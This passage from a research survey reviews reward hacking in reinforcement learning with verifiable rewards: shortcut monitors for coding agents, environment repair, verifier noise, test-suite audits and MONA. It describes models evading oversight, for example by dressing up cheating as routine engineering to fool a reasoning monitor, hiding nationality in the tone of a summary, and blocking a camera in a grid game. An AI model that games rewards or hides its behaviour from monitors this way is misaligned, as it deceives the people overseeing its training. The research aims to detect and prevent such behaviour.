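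The team then added a behaviour monitor to the training loop. It checks the commands, network requests, opened files and edits in every attempt, and lowers the reward when they match a known shortcut, such as opening the page with the original fix. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list. *The Verification Horizon* compares models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

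| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes that triggered the monitor | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The overall pass rate went down, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that took shortcuts.

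The definition of "clean" is weak because the same monitor was used both to penalize shortcuts and to classify passes as clean, so any shortcut it misses counts as honest work. Some of the 20-point gain could come from agents that learned to avoid the monitor's patterns. The monitor can also make the opposite error and count an agent as a cheat when it searched the project's history but then solved the problem by itself. Settling how much of the gain is real would take an outside check, such as hidden tests or a benchmark whose solutions don't exist anywhere, rather than more data from the same tests and monitor.

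### Penalise, discard or repair

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used such an outside check in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. A separate program tested whether each patch was really correct, and it played no part in training in the runs below. They used reinforcement learning on 256 small software projects with deliberate weaknesses to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been trained on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 that cheated. They compared several ways of responding to suspicious attempts. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the model really solved in at least one of eight attempts.

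| Response to suspicious attempts | Cheating over the whole training run | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 0% | 24.2% |
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from an AI monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on what the code does when run | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Dropping the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
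| Leaving the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the task | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

After step 67, the monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 1% of its cheating, because the model had learned to describe the cheating as routine engineering. The Qwen Team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise, so it is more like the penalty that worked. Dropping suspicious tasks had removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

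The repair method lets a suspicious attempt keep its reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding the trick. A second model writes a fix for the task, such as moving the expected results out of the agent's reach. The fix takes effect only if the task description and existing tests stay intact, the trick stops working, and known good solutions still pass. For tasks whose only fault is too few tests, the method generates five new inputs and runs the previously passing patches on them. If the patches produce different outputs for the same input, at least one patch is wrong, and the second model writes a new test.

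Repair did best, but most of the gain came from reliably withholding reward for cheating, whatever the method. Repair's 8.4-point lead over the better penalty is much less certain, because their uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. Lu and colleagues also argue that a false alarm does no harm, because no fix can reject a correct patch while accepting the known good ones. That assumes the tests treat all correct patches alike, and audits have found many test suites that don't.

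### Errors that mostly slow learning

Against all this stands a group of studies in which quite bad checkers did little damage. Most of them used random errors, like those of a test machine that is sometimes too busy. Let c be the share of answers that are right, t the chance that a right answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. A right answer's reward, minus the average for its group, is then on average

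(1 − c) · (t − f)

With c at 20%, a perfect checker gives right answers a push of +0.80. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones reduces the push to +0.68. It is still in the right direction, and the random mistakes average out over many prompts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the share of wrong answers shrinks when t, the pass rate for right answers, is greater than f, the pass rate for wrong ones. The share stays the same when the two rates are equal and grows when f is greater.

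Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts, so that failures earned reward and passes did not. If a fifth of the groups are reversed, they cancel the effect of another fifth, leaving 60% of the signal.

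Training with correct results raised the score on held-out problems from about 0.49 to 0.89. With results reversed for up to 20% of groups, the score was within one point of 0.89, and with 30% it was within about two, but it dropped sharply at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences, and at 20% noise the true loss could be nearly three points. Reversing 10% of the results for individual attempts lowered the best score by around four points, more than reversing 10% of whole groups did. Random noise can also do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model learned well with 40% of its rewards reversed, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

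Plesner and colleagues' title goes further than their experiment can support, because they draw new random errors each time a problem comes up. They acknowledge that this doesn't imitate a checker that makes the same mistakes every time.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation above treats f as fixed. But a systematic error depends on what the answer looks like, so f can be 5% on average and 100% for wrong answers with a particular feature. Among those answers, t − f can't be positive, and the reward doesn't discourage them. If the feature is easier to produce than a right answer, wrong answers with it become more common, and the average f rises.

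Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. They trained two small models that got about 20% of answers right at the start and about 90% after training with a correct checker.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
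| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the sum as usual. A model that wrote "python" produced code it couldn't run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging how much better or worse answers with a given feature are than their group, according to the correct checker. When a feature was common at the start, training collapsed if its answers were worse than average and stalled if they were better.

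The error rate before training predicted the final result poorly. The team limited the checker that accepted near misses to those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of errors it accepted, but the final result was worse, probably because the models learned to estimate consistently too high or too low.

Rejecting right answers did surprisingly little harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every right answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese. The OLMo model scattered repeated English words through its answer, which caused errors in the language detector.

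Using the correct checker on one training step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. The models mostly kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### A leaky test suite

Real test suites have systematic errors that nobody planted. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how these errors affect training, following a plan fixed in advance. The tasks again came from MBPP. One group of runs was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other was rewarded for passing a different set, about 105 per problem, which researchers had generated later. The setup was otherwise identical, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 250 problems, 400 steps and five runs for each test suite.

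Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed a larger set of tests. In training, runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than runs with the larger set. An inspection of all 2,821 programs that passed only the original tests found that about 48% were wrong, while most of the rest failed because of faults in the larger set. On held-out problems, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 points better. The estimated upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that the plan had set as the largest tolerable difference.

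The model also did not learn to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models showed no increase either, even in runs of 800 steps, although for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected. The models had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before reinforcement learning.

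These errors may have done so little damage because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem. The distinction between random and systematic errors doesn't explain it, since these errors are systematic and the same wrong program passes every time. On the problem that let through the most wrong programs, the 55 that were really wrong were all different. A policy can't turn such gaps into a habit that earns reward on other problems. In contrast, starting with "Certainly", listing the trains by name and looking up a published fix all work on many tasks, so each success makes the habit more likely on the next one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and small models on short problems may instead be too weak to find a general trick.

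The result in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) looks like the opposite, but it involved a third kind of error, in which answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Five newer training algorithms did no better than the standard one. The model can't trigger these errors at will, but the damage was steady because a wrong key rewards a mistake the model already tends to make and rejects the right answer.

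### Searching for accepted errors before training

Error rates are a poor guide to what a policy will exploit, so some audits look for the errors themselves. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested verifiers by fuzzing, a long-standing practice in software engineering of feeding programs odd inputs. For a given task, the fuzzer generates many kinds of wrong answers, such as a right number followed by a contradictory conclusion, and compares the verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter version.

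Ray's deliberately careless verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. These figures are weak evidence of how common such faults are, because Ray wrote the faults, the fixes and the wrong answers. They are more useful for showing which fixes matter. In maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching reduced it to zero.

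The same method found a weakness in math-verify, a widely available answer checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number somewhere without giving it as the final answer. A stricter alternative accepted none of them. Ray warns that stricter checkers can reject valid formats, although here both checkers accepted all 40 right answers. Another tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so a checker can get a perfect score on such a test without checking anything.

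For coding tasks, the auditor has to find a wrong patch that passes the tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ran the tests, and compared each passing patch with the official fix on a range of inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 tasks (22.4%) had a patch that passed but behaved differently from the official fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate therefore depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

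Two correct patches can behave differently on inputs that the task never mentions. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs the task describes. When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown part of the official fix as an example of what to avoid, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches that passed turned out to be the official fix.

Rajan also checked data that had already been used to train a model. Of 873 patches that passed their tests but did not match the official fix word for word, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input from the task description. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and 5.4% in a second training set. Two other AI reviewers mostly agreed, but no person checked the labels. One wrong patch had a special rule for the exact case in the test, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned prepared answers.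 The 6.9% and 5.4% rates are well below the 26% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, probably in part because Rajan's reviewer dismissed harmless differences such as the order of results.

An audit can underestimate or overestimate the danger. A policy in training makes thousands of attempts and may find a trick that a single attacker missed. But in Zhang's experiment, a policy earned reward from a gap for hundreds of steps without exploiting it further. Zhang's less intensive audit did at least predict where undeserved reward would be most common. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the problems this flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs in training failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the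 undeserved reward.

Repaired tests need as much checking as the originals. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of these tests rejected the official fix. An AI judge reported that seven tasks were repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Results improved when Rajan kept a new test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it, which produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the first training set.

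## Whether verifiable rewards are closer to outcome optimization

Persuasive writing can't change a test result, which might suggest that programmatic verifiers train a policy to achieve results, while human raters and reward models train it to win approval. If so, RLVR is a different kind of training from RLHF, and it could produce both abilities and cheating that no human judge would have encouraged.

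An outcome reward depends on the result the policy reaches, and a process reward depends on the steps it takes to get there. An approval reward depends on an overseer's opinion of an action, ideally given before anyone knows how it turned out.

Suppose the coding agent plans to speed up the sales report page by saving a copy for 24 hours. Timing the finished page would give an outcome reward. Checking each stage of the work, such as whether the agent found out why the page was slow before changing anything, would give a process reward. Having an engineer read the plan and judge whether it was a good idea would give an approval reward.

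### Three separate questions

These labels conflate three questions that developers can answer separately: who or what gives the verdict, what the verdict depends on, and how many of the policy's actions the reward covers.

The source of a reward doesn't determine whether it depends on the steps of a solution or on the result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) note in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a person who marks individual reasoning steps might assess the steps themselves or judge them by the result they led to. Programs can also judge steps, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where a program checks each building block of a solution against its declared types. Earlier work used trained reward models for this.

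The reach of a reward matters when a policy takes several actions in a row, such as editing a file, running it and editing it again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards as well as its own:

credit for action i = rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward that follows action i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 1, a test result after action 200 counts in full towards action 1. With γ at 0, each action is credited only with its own reward.

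| Case | Who judges | What the verdict depends on | How far back the reward reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof assistant checks each step of a proof | A program | Whether each step follows from the rules | One step if each step earns its own reward; the whole proof if only a finished proof does |
| A user gives a verdict on a finished project | A person | The result, as far as the user has noticed it | The whole project |
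| An AI judge reads a transcript of an agent's work | A language model | The actions, the agent's comments and any results in the transcript | The whole transcript if it gets one score |
| Tests run at the end of a long agent run | A program that people wrote | The final state of the files | Every action in the run |
| A checker compares a single maths answer with a reference | A program | The final answer | One action, because the policy writes the whole answer in one go |

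Although one is a person and the other a program, the user and the test suite are more alike than the two programs that check maths, because both judge a result and reward everything that led to it. The proof assistant is hard to classify because a proof consists of its steps, so accepting every step also means accepting the result. The AI judge gives an opinion, so its verdict is a form of approval, but if the transcript shows that the tests passed, that opinion will probably depend on the outcome.

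### The argument in four steps

The case for treating RLVR as outcome optimization goes like this:

1. A verifier's verdict depends on what an output does, whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. It can therefore reward solutions that no judge would have approved, or understood, beforehand.
3. It uses few enough resources to apply at the end of long runs.
4. So training against it selects for reaching results by any means that pass.

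This fairly describes a coding agent that works for hours and is then graded by a test suite. It fits a model that answers one maths question at a time much less well. Such a model only writes text, so it can guess, recall an answer from memory or reason badly, but it can't edit the checker or change the facts that the checker looks at. The conclusion also covers only what training selects for, not whether a policy selected for results comes to pursue them.

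### How much opinion a test contains

In a narrow sense, test results don't depend on opinion. *The Verification Horizon* points out that test rewards for coding agents depend only on the final state of the project, so neither the agent's explanation nor the way it worked affects the score. The same applies to answer checkers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its arguments did not become more persuasive.

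But people write the tests. Somebody decided that two seconds was fast enough for the sales report page and that the totals mattered more than the time of the last update. A test can therefore encode a person's approval. Tests vary greatly in how much they depend on opinion. The primes below 20 add up to 77 whatever anyone thinks, while a test that accepts only the string "0-0-0" enforces one developer's preference. Even a maths checker depends on a decision about what counts as success. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but correct if the designer wanted only the answer.

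Frozen approval still differs from live approval because the person approves a rule before seeing any output. The policy can't persuade them with its output, but the rule can accept outputs they would have rejected on sight. For example, an engineer who wrote the two-second test would probably refuse a plan to show yesterday's orders, but the test accepts it. A verifier checks what the output does, but only in the respects that somebody chose in advance, so it keeps that person's blind spots.

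### Solutions nobody would have approved beforehand

Designers can use outcome rewards even when they don't know how to achieve the outcome themselves. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can measure a layout's area and power use, so an outcome reward doesn't require a theory of what makes a layout good, whereas judging each design step would take detailed expert knowledge.

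*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues add that the move could be trusted only because the rules of Go specify winning exactly. If a reward has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw, and the overseers may not be able to tell which.

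Human verdicts can reward surprising solutions too. A customer may be pleased with a working program built by a method they would never have agreed to, and Cursor's reward for edits that users keep works in much the same way. Some automated checks penalize unusual solutions. For example, a test that requires a particular function name rejects a solution that uses another. A proof checker judges steps, but it still accepts a proof by a route that no mathematician would have suggested. Whether a source can reward an unexpected method depends on whether the judge has to understand the method before giving a verdict. Automated checks never have to, and people have to only when developers ask them to judge the method.

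### Verdicts at the end of a long run

Running a test suite after a long agent run usually takes little compute compared with the run itself, but tests cover the longest tasks least. For projects built from scratch, *The Verification Horizon* says, the specification leaves most of the implementation open, so no test suite prepared in advance can cover it. The Qwen Team instead used an AI agent that checks the finished code against the specification over several rounds. Training data filtered by this agent worked better than the same amount of data picked at random. The agent judges the outcome of a long run, but the signal comes from an AI judge rather than from tests.

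Both human and automated verdicts can also reward either a single action or a long series of actions. A developer can have a program judge each action and set γ to 0, so that each verdict counts only for that action, or can hold back a person's verdict until the end of a month-long project. Human verdicts that reward a long series of actions bring the same dangers that people associate with verifiers. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that trains on its users' total satisfaction over many conversations and could raise its reward by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Training would not reward such steering if users rated each action separately and each rating counted only for that action, because the action that changed a user's preferences would get no credit for the later satisfaction.

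### Right answers by wrong steps

A model that can only write text can still reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens when training rewards only the final answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers.

The outcome-trained model began with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of up to five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained to imitate the ones with the right final answer. The process-trained model learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. Two other models were trained against reward models. One reward model had learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other whether the steps so far were right. The second learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first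 serious mistake.

In the final test, each system generated 96 solutions and used a reward model to help choose one. For each system, people then checked 200 solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model that predicts the final answer's correctness | 13.8% | 5.5% |
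| Imitation, then a reward model that judges steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The final answers were about equally good, but the model trained directly on them reached them by faulty steps about three times as often as the model that imitated people. In one example, which the team picked for its oddness, the model correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The estimates of faulty steps are rough. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

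Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. Training against it therefore brought some of the benefits of judging the process without using step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution reaches the right outcome, and the model's written reasoning also gets better at judging the steps.

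This probably works because a wrong step in maths rarely leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect bad processes to produce good outcomes more often in other areas, such as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. The result is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards would teach good methods to an agent that sells things or runs a server.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using harder problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels picked the best of many solutions by a model based on GPT-4, and its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 problems from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, its picks were right 72.9%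 of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, and the answer-based one from ten times as many, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models that learned from identical solutions, using the large step-judging model instead of human labellers. The small models trained on step labels still performed better for every amount of data. They attribute this to more precise feedback, since a step label shows where the first mistake is. A wrong final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, which adds little information on hard problems because most solutions contain one.

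The study is often cited in favour of process rewards, but no policy was trained against either reward model, so the results show which one better recognises good solutions, not which one would remain reliable in training. Its process labels also contained a good deal of outcome information. The labellers could see the correct final answer, and an automatic answer check had selected mostly wrong solutions for them to read, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

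Later evidence suggests that judging steps gives no protection if the judge is a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit quirks in such a reward model without reasoning any better. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rewording a policy's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained. In another, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a step-judging reward model scored its answers. Checking steps with a program avoids this problem, but it only works when the steps can be checked that way.

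### Shortening the reward's reach

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the verdicts the same and changed only how far back they reached. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), gives an action credit only for its own reward. To stop the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, and this approval becomes part of the reward:

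credit for action i = rᵢ (immediate reward) + aᵢ (approval)

In MONA, the overseer may consider an action's predicted effects however far in the future, but must judge the action before seeing them. The idea goes back to the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple model of the two methods.

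In the first experiment, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. A language model scored each test for correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its second reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The best way to cheat is to write correct but trivial tests.

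Suppose careful and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the agent's programs later pass 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the pass rate to the correctness reward, for a total of 1.5 for careful tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA uses only the correctness reward, which is 0.9 for both, so it doesn't favor either kind.

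The experiment showed the same pattern. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that often all had the same expected output. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on good tests that it had never seen. The team ran each method ten times. Both methods rewarded the program based on test results, so automated checking alone did not cause the cheating. The cheating appeared when those results also rewarded the agent's earlier step of writing the tests.

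The second experiment had no executable tests, but it had correct answers to check against. An agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced its score. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, whom it should accept, one summary described the applicant's debts as very low compared with income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, whom it should reject, the summary emphasised how little money was left over. The MONA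 agent scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still passed the information on through tone. The team thinks the model tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third experiment was a small grid game. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and then score twice. If scoring once takes 5 moves and blocking the camera to score twice takes 15, the agent earns 0.95 for the first and 1.85 for the second, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole game prefers to block the camera. An agent with a one-move horizon has no reason to do so, because blocking the camera loses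 0.01 and earns no approval. As the team gradually lengthened the horizon, the agent went from failing the task to doing it properly and then to cheating. Noisier approval required a longer horizon for good results.

Approval protects against this incentive only if it doesn't depend on outcomes. In the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's approval with the result a frozen copy of the model reached from the rewritten application. The frozen copy used nationality, so the agent soon learned again to pass on nationality without the monitor catching it. The same problem therefore returns if an overseer waits for results before approving, whether that overseer is a person, a model or a program.

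MONA does not prevent cheating within a single action. In the programming task, for example, the agent could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. The agent also still gains by persuading the overseer that its current action is good, and it would be unlikely to learn something like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They designed their experiments to produce cheating, and in the programming task they told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

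Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the grid game further. In the original team's released results for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned approval signal, calculated as the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task.

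These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may have had too little training. An agent that rarely finishes the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat at it. Heath's experiment therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe in a competent agent.

Training on ratings of single chat replies and training on single maths answers both have a one-action horizon, so the model can't gain from setting up a later reward. In this respect, RLVR on maths is closer to RLHF on single replies than to RLVR on long coding tasks.

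### Gains from random rewards

If training selects for whatever passes, its gains should depend on what the verifier accepts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by making the verifier useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text, for 300 steps with the usual RLVR method and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before those steps, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

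| What earned a reward of 1 | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 76.5% |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 73.5% |
| A coin toss | 70.8% |
| Any answer placed in a box, as the prompt required | 63.2% |

Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On OLMo and Llama models, the useless rewards helped little or did harm. Shao and colleagues concluded that RLVR largely brings out abilities a model already has, at least at the scale of open research.

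They first traced the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the useless rewards, the share with code rose to about 90%. The increase in code can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have raised the score to about 58%. Even a share of 100% would have raised it only to 61%, ten points below the result with random rewards.

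A coin toss changes the model in a consistent direction, which is odd because the pushes it produces should cancel out. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move the probability of each word, typically to within 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 85%, whose upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach. The rule can therefore push the word back up after a large fall but can never push it down after a rise, so likely words become more likely. A word with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and the effect largely disappears.

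The outputs the model is likely to produce then matter a great deal, and Wu and colleagues argue that for Qwen these include memorised test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed no problems word for word. Part of the gain was also a measurement artefact, because the usual chat format lowered the untrained model's score and training mostly restored what it could already do without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to such studies, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter has a few examples in its prompt.

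To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems, and rewards for wrong answers made the model collapse. The comparison somewhat favours correct rewards, because they scored how close each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the model more information than the usual pass or fail.

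Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they trained Qwen with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and switching it off often improved the results. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. The accuracy of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, but collapsed soon afterwards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may well have memorised problems too, did not gain as much.

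Their evidence against memorisation is weaker than it looks, because they say the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. They also reason that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, which explains why random rewards might not hurt a strong model, but not why they would help it. For a group of 16 answers with n right ones, perfect rewards would give the right answers a total push of n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards give them an average push of zero, so the strong model loses less because it had less to gain from perfect rewards.

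Researchers also disagree about whether the gains are real. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the tests. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) explains the gains as memorisation and identifies the layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

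The evidence is more consistent on new problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage in the experiments of Shao and colleagues, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random rewards can't favour one way of passing over another, so the part of RLVR's gain that they reproduce is not evidence of selection for results. Subtracting that part leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points on MATH-500 and seems to leave most of the gain on problems the model has never seen.

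## What a trained model comes to pursue

A reward determines which outputs become more likely, but not what the model aims for when it writes them. Models with different aims can earn the same reward throughout training and behave differently only later.

Suppose an engineer improves the sales report page's tests by adding one that places an order between visits. Three coding agents each write the query patch, and all three earn a reward of 1. One aims at the task, a fast page with current totals. Another aims at the check, doing whatever makes the tests pass. The third aims at the judge's favour, working out who or what will grade the patch and writing what it expects that grader to reward. "Aim" here describes only how an agent's behaviour changes when its situation changes.

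| Situation | Aims at the task | Aims at the check | Aims at the judge's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests place a new order | Query patch | Query patch | Query patch |
| The tests miss new orders | Query patch | Either patch | Either patch |
| The tests miss new orders, but the agent believes an engineer's review decides the reward | Query patch | Either patch | Whichever patch the engineer would prefer |
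| The tests miss new orders, and the agent believes nobody is grading | Query patch | Either patch | Hard to predict |

Training in the first situation can't distinguish the three agents. The agent that seeks the judge's approval does good work whenever a competent grader is watching, and its training record contains no evidence of what it does otherwise.

### Reward without a goal of reward

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained model need not come to pursue reward. The update rule uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations produced a well-rewarded answer, and the model itself never receives it. A model can therefore reliably get high reward without any concept of reward.

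In one well-known experiment, a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The models learned to mention goblins, which they could have done without knowing they had a grader. OpenAI then trained newer models on their outputs, which spread the habit.

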